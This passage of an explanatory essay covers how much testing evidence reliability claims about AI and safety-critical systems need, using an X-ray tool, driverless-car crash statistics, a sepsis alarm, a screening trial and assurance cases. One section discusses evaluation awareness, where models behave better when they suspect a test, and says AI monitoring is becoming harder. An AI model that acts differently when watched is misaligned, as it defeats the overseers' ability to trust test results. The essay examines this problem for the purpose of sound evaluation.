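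*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) extends computational reliabilism to people and AI systems working together, and to third parties such as patients. Its signs of a reliable process include results for each group of patients, a defined scope of use, a record of software versions, and a named person responsible for outcomes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also places part of the responsibility outside the technology. It recommends safeguards in the system's design, steps by developers to show that they are trustworthy, and oversight by outside bodies.

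A completed claim can still be false or rest on weak evidence, but each part gives a critic something specific to challenge. For example, a developer might dispute the context by objecting that the hospital's images are unusual, and a radiologist who thinks healed fractures matter might dispute the task.

### How low must the error rate be?

Shen recommends weighing a system's trustworthiness against the risks and consequences of errors when deciding how closely people should supervise it. A simple comparison of expected costs gives a starting point. Suppose the tool has cleared an image and the hospital is deciding whether to pay a radiologist to review it. Four quantities matter:

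- p is the error rate, the chance that the clearance is wrong.
- L is the average loss from an error that nobody catches.
- d is the share of errors that a review would catch.
- c is the cost of the review.

On average, a review prevents a loss of d × p × L. Relying on the tool without review is reasonable when this is no more than the review costs:

d × p × L ≤ c, or equivalently p ≤ c / (d × L).

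Suppose a missed disease costs £50,000 on average, a review costs £20, and the reviewer catches every error. The highest acceptable error rate is then 20 / 50,000 = 0.0004, or one wrong clearance in 2,500. At that rate, 10,000 clearances would include four errors and cause £200,000 of losses, the same as reviewing them all would cost. If the tool's error rate were one in a thousand, each clearance would carry an expected loss of £50, and the hospital should pay for the review.

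The acceptable error rate depends heavily on the stakes:

| Use | Loss per error (L) | Cost of review (c) | Share caught (d) | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting holiday photographs | £0.10 | £0.05 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clearing chest X-rays | £50,000 | £20 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| Clearing chest X-rays, with a less careful reviewer | £50,000 | £20 | 0.8 | 0.0005 |
| Clearing chest X-rays, with a much higher value on each missed disease | £2,000,000 | £20 | 1 | 0.00001 |

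A less careful reviewer raises the acceptable error rate because the review is worth less, even though the tool is no safer. The hospital might do better to improve the review or stop using the tool, but the formula includes neither option. The hospital also shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch every error. Ferrario and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people and AI systems working together on prediction tasks did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

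The value of c should also include more than a radiologist's pay. Rereading healthy chests takes time from sicker patients, and a reviewer can wrongly overrule the tool and send a healthy person for further scans. Including these harms raises c and makes it more reasonable to rely on the tool. But the hospital also learns from reviews how often the tool is wrong. If it stopped reviewing cleared images, it would no longer know whether p was still below the limit, so it should keep rechecking a sample even when reviewing every image is not worthwhile under the formula.

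The formula adds up losses regardless of who suffers them. The hospital pays for the review, but the patient bears most of the harm from a missed tumour. If the hospital counted only the compensation it expected to pay, say £5,000 per error on average, it would accept an error rate of 0.004, ten times the previous rate. Making the hospital or developer fully liable would narrow this gap, though patients who never learn why their diagnosis was late will not claim compensation. The formula also treats four errors in one hospital the same as one error in each of four hospitals, although a fault that repeatedly harms the same group of patients is unfair to them.

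Economists can assign a monetary value to a death to compare policies, but people disagree about the value, and the last row of the table shows how much the answer depends on it. The hospital should therefore publish the value it uses and ask patients what they think of it. The hospital may also have made promises that are not included in the calculation. If it has told patients that a radiologist will read every X-ray, it has to keep that promise or tell them its policy has changed, even if the tool's error rate is well below the limit.

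## How much testing does a high-stakes claim need?

The hospital has set a limit of four wrong clearances in 10,000, based on the cost of reviews and the harm from missed disease. Before starting a silent trial to test whether its X-ray tool meets this limit, the hospital has to decide how many cleared images the radiologists should read.

### A test without errors

Suppose the tool's true error rate is p. The chance that one cleared image is correct is 1 − p, and if the cases are independent, the chance that n of them are all correct is (1 − p)^n. A tool with a high error rate is unlikely to get through a long test without a mistake, so a clean test is evidence against high values of p. Statisticians usually report a 95% upper bound, which is the value of p that solves

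(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is roughly

p ≈ 3/n.

For a limit of 0.0004, the hospital needs 3/0.0004 = 7,500 cleared images with no errors. If the tool clears half of the X-rays it sees, the hospital has to collect 15,000 X-rays. At £20 a reading, checking the cleared ones costs £150,000. If women over 70 make up a tenth of the cleared images and the hospital wants the same assurance for them, it needs either 75,000 cleared images or a sample that deliberately includes more women over 70.

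A tool with an error rate right at the limit would pass the test with no errors by luck only one time in twenty. That does not mean a tool that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a developer tests 20 versions that are all right at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, so the hospital should ask how many versions the developer tried.

### A test with a few errors

A good tool can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true error rate is one in 10,000, a quarter of the hospital's limit, it has only a 47% chance of getting through 7,500 images without an error. The hospital could allow a few errors, but then it needs a longer test.

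Suppose the tool makes three errors in 10,000 clearances. The estimated error rate is 0.0003, which is below the limit, but a considerably worse tool could easily have produced the same result. The upper bound is now the rate at which three or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time. It is about 0.00078, almost twice the limit, so the hospital cannot yet claim the tool is good enough.

| Errors in the test | Cleared images needed to show a rate below 0.0004 |
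|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 |
| 1 | 11,900 |
| 2 | 15,700 |
| 3 | 19,400 |
| 5 | 26,300 |

A tool with a true error rate of one in 10,000 would have an 87% chance of passing the test that allows three errors. But the hospital has to choose the test before it starts. If it plans to read 7,500 images, finds one error and then carries on to 11,900, the risk of accepting a tool right at the limit rises from 5% to about 8%, because the tool gets a second chance to pass.

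### When the arithmetic fails

These figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 7,500 images come from 2,500 patients with three X-rays each, the tool may get all three of a patient's images right or all three wrong. In the worst case, the hospital has only 2,500 independent cases, and the upper bound rises to 0.0012.

The tool also has to stay the same throughout the test. If the radiologists find an error and the developer corrects it, the hospital cannot discard the error and continue the count, because it is now testing a different program. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. They think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the corrected software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

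The radiologists also have to recognise the tool's errors. If they notice only 80% of the diseased images that the tool clears, the hospital needs about 9,400 apparently clean cases instead of 7,500. Even that is optimistic, because a tumour too faint for the tool may also be too faint for the radiologist. The hospital could find some of these tumours by following the patients for a year or two, but that would delay the results.

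Finally, the test cases have to come from the same conditions as later use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A test with no failures therefore gives no upper bound on the failure rate at a hospital with different machines and patients. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

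### One failure in a billion hours

A busy hospital can collect 7,500 cleared images, but some safety requirements are much stricter. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation for a critical system on a civil airliner. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many other critical systems that could fail.

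By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this limit takes three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years with one copy of the system running, or 34 years with 10,000 copies. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates that, for a limit ten times stricter, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000. The paper adds that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

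Engineers can try to shorten testing by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating from the improvement, but later fixes improve the program less. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later fixes remove rarer ones. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that its developers debugged in this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

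Butler and Finelli extrapolated the progress of six programs from an earlier experiment. They generously assumed that the early trend would continue until the programs reached the required reliability. Even so, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Testing can be quicker if a system handles few cases in use and a computer can run test cases fast. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need 1.3 years of testing, while a flight control system would need more than a million years. An X-ray tool can also process stored images far faster than new ones arrive. But testers have to check whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out, and for X-rays this takes a radiologist.

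Another approach is to have three separately written programs vote on each answer. If each program fails independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programs written by different people may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version.

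Rare shared errors are also hard to find. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. A hospital that bought a second AI tool to check the first would have a similar problem, since both might miss the same faint tumours.

Running a model on many inputs, as Shen recommends, may be enough to support a limit of four failures in 10,000, but nobody can run a flight control system for three billion hours before its first flight. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that a limit of one failure in a billion requires both testing and a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers shape its behaviour by experiment on a limited set of examples and cannot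 follow its internal workings in detail. They prefer to surround AI components with simpler systems that can catch their errors.

Engineers can also design the system around a program so that no single program has to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. By the 3/n rule, showing that a program meets the 1-in-10,000 limit takes 30,000 failure-free demands, which is at least possible.

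### How many miles for a driverless car?

Driverless cars are an intermediate case because road injuries are common enough to count, but deaths are much rarer. In the United States in 2013, there were 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used these rates to calculate how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. The formula for a test without failures is the same as for the X-ray tool, with miles in place of images.

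| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| With no failures, that the rate is no higher than for humans | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| That the rate is 20% lower than for humans | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The longer distances are more realistic, because driverless cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. If they were only 5% safer than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles to show it. The human death rate also changes, and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and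 recommended supplementing test-driving with other methods, including simulations and pilot studies.

By late 2015, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project became Waymo, whose taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 841 more crashes that injured someone over the same distance in the same areas. Its taxis had 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The difference varies by type of crash.

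| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these include cases where another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

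Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than expected from human drivers. Its figures imply three such crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. The same calculation used for three errors in 10,000 X-rays gives an upper bound of about 0.029 crashes per million miles. The human rate is 0.21, about seven times that bound, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The count leaves out any crash for which Waymo could not get a police report in time.

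Waymo has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it includes them in its other categories but gives no separate figure. Its mileage is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require even with no deaths, and one death would raise that requirement to about 435 million. Waymo also cites a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that human drivers would not have.

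### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo's crash figures for human drivers come from police records in the counties where it operates, and cover only the types of road it drives on, which excludes motorways. Waymo gives more weight to areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. These adjustments do not account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

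Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns against comparing a low-risk service with an average that includes riskier conditions. He also warns that an average can hide concentrations of risk. For example, a fleet could reduce crashes overall while putting cyclists in more danger. Waymo's figures for cyclists and pedestrians address that concern, but they do not show whether other risks are concentrated on particular streets or among particular groups of people.

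The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate comparable local crash rates for sober drivers or professional taxi drivers. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used a stricter standard in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models, which have better safety features than older cars.

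*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports a different objection from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo has covered only a tiny fraction of that. This objection is weak for common crashes, because the precision of the result depends on the number of Waymo's own miles and crashes. The 3/n rule does not include the miles other people drive. The objection is stronger for deaths and for unusual situations that Waymo's cars may not have met yet.

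Some of Waymo's cars drive without passengers, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Waymo replies that its figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the difference.

Outside researchers found a smaller but still large reduction. Over about 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical of the study because data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes.

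Other critics think crash rates leave too much out. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026), by two people who worked on safety at the taxi company Lyft, accepts that driverless cars crash less but argues that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that in some cases even a software fix did not solve the problem.

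| Claim about Waymo's cars | Does the record support it? |
|---|---|
| They have had fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on ordinary streets in these five areas | Yes |
| They have had fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone | Yes, though from only three events |
| They cause fewer deaths | Not yet |
| The newest software is safer than a human driver | Only indirectly, because the record combines many versions |
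| They are safer than sober, attentive drivers | Not directly |
| They are safer on motorways or in snow | No, because the comparison includes neither |
| Their passengers are safer in every respect | No, because the record covers only crashes |

A company that keeps improving its software has trouble collecting enough evidence about any one version. To show from its own record that it has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so this would take weeks. To make the same comparison for deaths at five million miles a week, Waymo would have to leave the software unchanged for over a year, even if nobody died.

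Most of this evidence became available only after Waymo had put its cars on public roads, where they could hurt people. Waymo says it uses other methods to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, then checks those decisions against the crash record. The hospital is in a better position because it can run a silent trial first. A silent trial of a self-driving car, with a human driving, can't show how other drivers would have responded to the system's own driving.

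### Starting from what people already believe

The 3/n rule uses only the test results, but the hospital usually knows something about the tool beforehand. Bayesian statistics can take this into account. The hospital first describes how likely it considers each possible error rate, which is called its prior belief. Bayes' theorem then gives the belief it should hold after seeing the results. The hospital can now say there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 0.0004, a statement the 3/n rule does not allow.

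If the hospital considers every error rate equally likely at first, it still needs about 7,500 clean cases. But suppose the tool is a small revision of a version that cleared 8,000 images at the same hospital without an error, and engineers who know the design think the changes will barely affect how the tool reads an image. If the hospital counts each old case as half a new one, it starts with 4,000 clean cases and needs only about 3,500 more.

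The hospital has avoided more than half of the testing by relying on the engineers' judgement. Giving the old cases half weight amounts to being about 80% sure that the new version meets the limit before testing it. If the engineers are wrong and the old cases are irrelevant, 3,500 clean cases give an upper bound of 0.00086, more than twice the limit.

For extremely rare failures, the prior belief does nearly all the work. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who begins with no particular view of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. They calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours as

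t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a billion failure-free hours, the chance of another billion is therefore only 50%. In another example, the observer can test a system for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini show that the observer would have to be almost that confident before the test began. In one version of the example, the prior chance would have to be about 46%.

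A strong prior belief therefore needs evidence of its own, and a developer's good record provides less than one might expect. If all ten of a developer's earlier products met their safety requirements, and the observer had no view beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives the next product a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) of falling short. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

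The hospital should therefore publish the weight it gave to the old cases and explain why it chose that weight. At full weight, the hospital could approve the revised tool without testing it. A regulator who gives the old cases a quarter of full weight would ask for about 5,500 new cases, and one who gives them no weight would ask for 7,500.

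## When does evidence from one setting hold in another?

The hospital has to judge how alike the two versions are before deciding how much the old version's record should count towards the new one. It has to make a similar judgement when it buys a tool that another hospital has tested. The software may be identical, but the patients, X-ray machines and staff are different, and any of these can change how often the tool is wrong.

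*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole system in use, which a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) cannot establish. Jacovi and colleagues similarly count the context as part of the contract. A model that classifies medical samples can do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with unusual features, even though the contract looks the same.

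### One tool in two hospitals

The claim about the X-ray tool covered only adults referred by family doctors. Hospitals also use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave their beds. These images are usually harder to read because the patient is often lying down and tubes or wires may hide part of the chest.

Suppose two other hospitals want to use the tool for all their adult patients. When it clears a routine scan, it is wrong 0.0002 of the time, or once in 5,000. When it clears a bedside scan, it is wrong 0.004 of the time, or once in 250. If b is the share of cleared images that are bedside scans, then

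overall error rate = (1 − b) × 0.0002 + b × 0.004.

| Share of bedside scans | Calculation | Overall error rate | Compared with the limit of 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 × 0.0002 + 0.02 × 0.004 | 0.00028 | Within it |
| 30% | 0.70 × 0.0002 + 0.30 × 0.004 | 0.0013 | More than three times as high |

The tool breaks the limit when more than about 5% of the images it clears are bedside scans. The second hospital could harm patients by relying on an honest test result published by the first.

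The second hospital can still use the first one's evidence if it has a separate error rate for each kind of scan, because it can then put its own share of bedside scans into the formula. But the first hospital may know little about bedside scans. A test of 7,500 cleared images would include only 150 of them, and the tool would have a 55% chance of getting all 150 right. Even if it did, the hospital could conclude only that the error rate for bedside scans is below about 2%, which is 50 times the limit.

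Bedside patients face the same risk at both hospitals, even though the first hospital's overall error rate is within the limit. Both hospitals should therefore send bedside scans to a radiologist. The error rate for the remaining images would then be 0.0002 at both hospitals.

The formula assumes that the error rate for each kind of scan is the same everywhere, which may be false. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learned to detect hip fractures in X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random patient with a fracture than to a random patient without one, was 0.78. Guessing scores 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the request.

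The model seems to have learned a lot from how the hospitals handled patients likely to have a fracture, and little from the bones. It might do much worse at a hospital that uses one scanner for everyone, even if the patients were the same.

### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment can save a patient's life. In 2018, the American company Epic Systems released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic had developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

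In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they measured 0.63.

| What happened at Michigan | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| The patient had sepsis | 2,552 |
| The model raised an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
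| The model raised an alert and the patient had sepsis | 843 (12% of stays with an alert) |
| The patient had sepsis and the model raised no alert | 1,709 (67% of stays with sepsis) |

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. An alarm is most useful when it catches a case that doctors have overlooked, but the model caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

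Singh explains the gap between the two AUCs in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the American health authorities and left out scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh thinks Epic's definition of sepsis matters less to hospitals and patients, but does not think its analysis was wrong.

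Epic and Michigan were therefore testing the model against different contracts. Epic's contract was to predict the sepsis that doctors would recognise, at about the time they recognised it, but hospitals wanted an earlier warning. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study that supports this explanation. The model did no better than chance when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received any tests or treatment for sepsis.

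The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied by hospital. In a study of nine hospitals, it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs from outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure.

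Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using records of its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and it did better at every site. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

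The new version of the sepsis alarm still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, it had to go off at a score of 14 out of 100 at Michigan but at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss more cases. The alarm also remains a burden, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within the next 12 hours.

The alarm was already in use when Wong and colleagues tested it, which may have made it look more accurate than it was. They counted an infection as suspected only if a doctor ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, making the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

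Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*) avoided the problem by running the second version of the sepsis model silently in a Massachusetts hospital network. Over the same months, its AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The AUC also ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

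A model can also score well overall because many of the cases are easy. Under the sepsis definition used to train the model, its AUC over each patient's whole visit was 0.89. But 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The 0.75 figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants the alarm mainly for its wards.

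### Testing the whole workflow

Even a good local test may measure only the software. Whether patients benefit also depends on what staff do with its output, and a randomised trial is the clearest way to find out. One of the largest for medical AI is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports results for the trial's main outcome.

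Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

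| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they only just could. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, and it may be better. The estimate is imprecise because even this many women had only about 175 interval cancers.

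The result for sensitivity is stronger, because a gap that large would be unlikely if the two kinds of screening were equally sensitive. AI-supported screening also reduced radiologists' reading work without sending more healthy women for further tests.

A benchmark compares a program's answers with a set of known answers, so it cannot show whether radiologists become careless when the program rates an image as low-risk, or waste time on its false alarms. The MASAI result includes any such effects. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the two groups were alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the way the clinics screened them.

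Interval cancers are also a better check than another expert's opinion. In a study cited by Van Calster and colleagues, seven expert radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia and were unanimous on only 52. A benchmark labelled by radiologists includes such doubtful cases, whereas a trial that follows patients for two years can reveal some of the tumours that radiologists miss.

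But a randomised trial also takes place in a particular setting. MASAI offers little support for the hypothetical X-ray tool, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Its participants were Swedish women. The results came out three years after the last participant joined, and by then clinics elsewhere may be using newer software.

After a successful silent trial, the hospital could run its own randomised trial. It would assign some patients to the tool and others to a radiologist, then compare how many in each group receive a late diagnosis. Wrong clearances should be much rarer than interval cancers, so the trial would probably need many other hospitals to take part.

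### When evidence expires

The invented hospital put an expiry date on its claim about the X-ray tool. Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiry date, though usually nobody states it. Their examples include EuroSCORE, which estimates a heart surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital. Researchers compared its estimates with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

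| Period | Average risk according to EuroSCORE | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the study | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the study | 7.6% | 2.8% |

By the end, the average estimate was almost three times too high. Care had improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients. EuroSCORE's AUC showed no steady decline, because the model still separated higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed that the risk estimates it gave patients were too high.

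Using a model can also make it less accurate. If a sepsis alarm leads doctors to treat high-risk patients early, fewer of them develop sepsis, and the model's predicted risks begin to look too high. A hospital that switched the alarm off for this reason could lose the benefit of early treatment.

The hospital's rechecks of a random sample of cleared X-rays would detect a change slowly. Suppose the tool clears 50 images a day and a radiologist rechecks five of them. If the hospital starts using the tool on its wards, and bedside scans rise from 2% to 30% of the cleared images, the error rate rises to 0.0013. The radiologist would then find an error about once every five months, during which about ten patients would receive a false all-clear.

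The hospital could notice the change much sooner by counting bedside scans, which would rise from about one a day to 15. It should therefore monitor the tool's inputs as well as its errors. It can also track patients' ages, the machines that took the images, and the share of images the tool clears. It still needs the rechecks, because it can't tell from these figures whether a particular clearance is right, and it may not think to count the thing that changes.

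Software updates can also invalidate old evidence, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns, but developers might put off useful repairs if every update needed a full new test. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

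A plan for the X-ray tool might let the developer adapt it to a new model of X-ray machine if the new version passes a test on images from that machine. The plan might require a new application for any change that lets the tool clear children's X-rays. The plan is useful only if its tests are strict enough. A developer that checks each update on the same few thousand stored images could gradually fit the tool to those images without making it safer for new patients.

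### Models that suspect a test

Some AI systems can recognise that they may be in a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This can matter a great deal in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model may behave better when it suspects a test, just as people often drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. A tester cannot simply assume that it won't. If suspicion does change the model's behaviour, testing differs from ordinary use in a way that matters, much as routine scans differ from bedside ones.

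A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly weaken a good test result. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test cases but considers in 960 of them that it might be in a test. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful behaviour. But if suspicion changes its behaviour, only the other 40 cases are good evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound rises to about 7%. At that rate, testers would need 25,000 cases to collect 1,000 without suspicion. Those 1,000 might also be unusual in some way, or the model might have been suspicious without showing it.

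If a model may have detected that it was being tested, a bad result loses much less of its value as evidence than a good one does. Harmful behavior in such a test is still a good reason not to trust the model.

The X-ray tool is unlikely to have this problem, because it only classifies images and receives them in a silent trial exactly as it would in use. The hospital's chat assistant is more likely to have it, because it may reason about its situation before answering. Records of how the assistant behaves with real patients would help, but the UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this kind of monitoring is also becoming harder. Developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, and several of the properties that make these reviews work are weakening.

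If the assistant suspects it is being tested when it passes its tests, the hospital has evidence that it behaves well when it thinks someone may be checking. That may be enough for an assistant that only explains appointment letters. Before letting it change medical records or decide which patients a doctor sees first, the hospital would need evidence that it behaves equally well when it doesn't suspect a test, or safeguards that prevent serious harm if it doesn't behave as well.

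## How is evidence turned into an argument that others can test?

The hospital has run a silent trial, decided which images its X-ray tool may handle and planned regular rechecks. If it sent only its records to a regulator, the regulator would have to work out why they show that the tool is safe. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power avoid this problem by writing an assurance case, an argument that links a claim about a system to evidence and assumptions.

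*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular operating context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument should be defensible, so whoever makes it should expect others to attack it.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an assurance case as a hierarchy. The top claim rests on several sub-claims, each of which rests on further sub-claims or directly on evidence. At every step, whoever writes the case has to explain why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one.

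### A case for the X-ray tool

Suppose the hospital's top claim is that version 4.2 of the tool can safely clear chest X-rays of adults referred by family doctors for the next 12 months. "Safely" means the tool's error rate stays within the hospital's limit of 0.0004 and using the tool does not delay anyone else's care. In the silent trial, radiologists read 19,400 cleared images and found two errors. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore 0.00032, which is below the limit.

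| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
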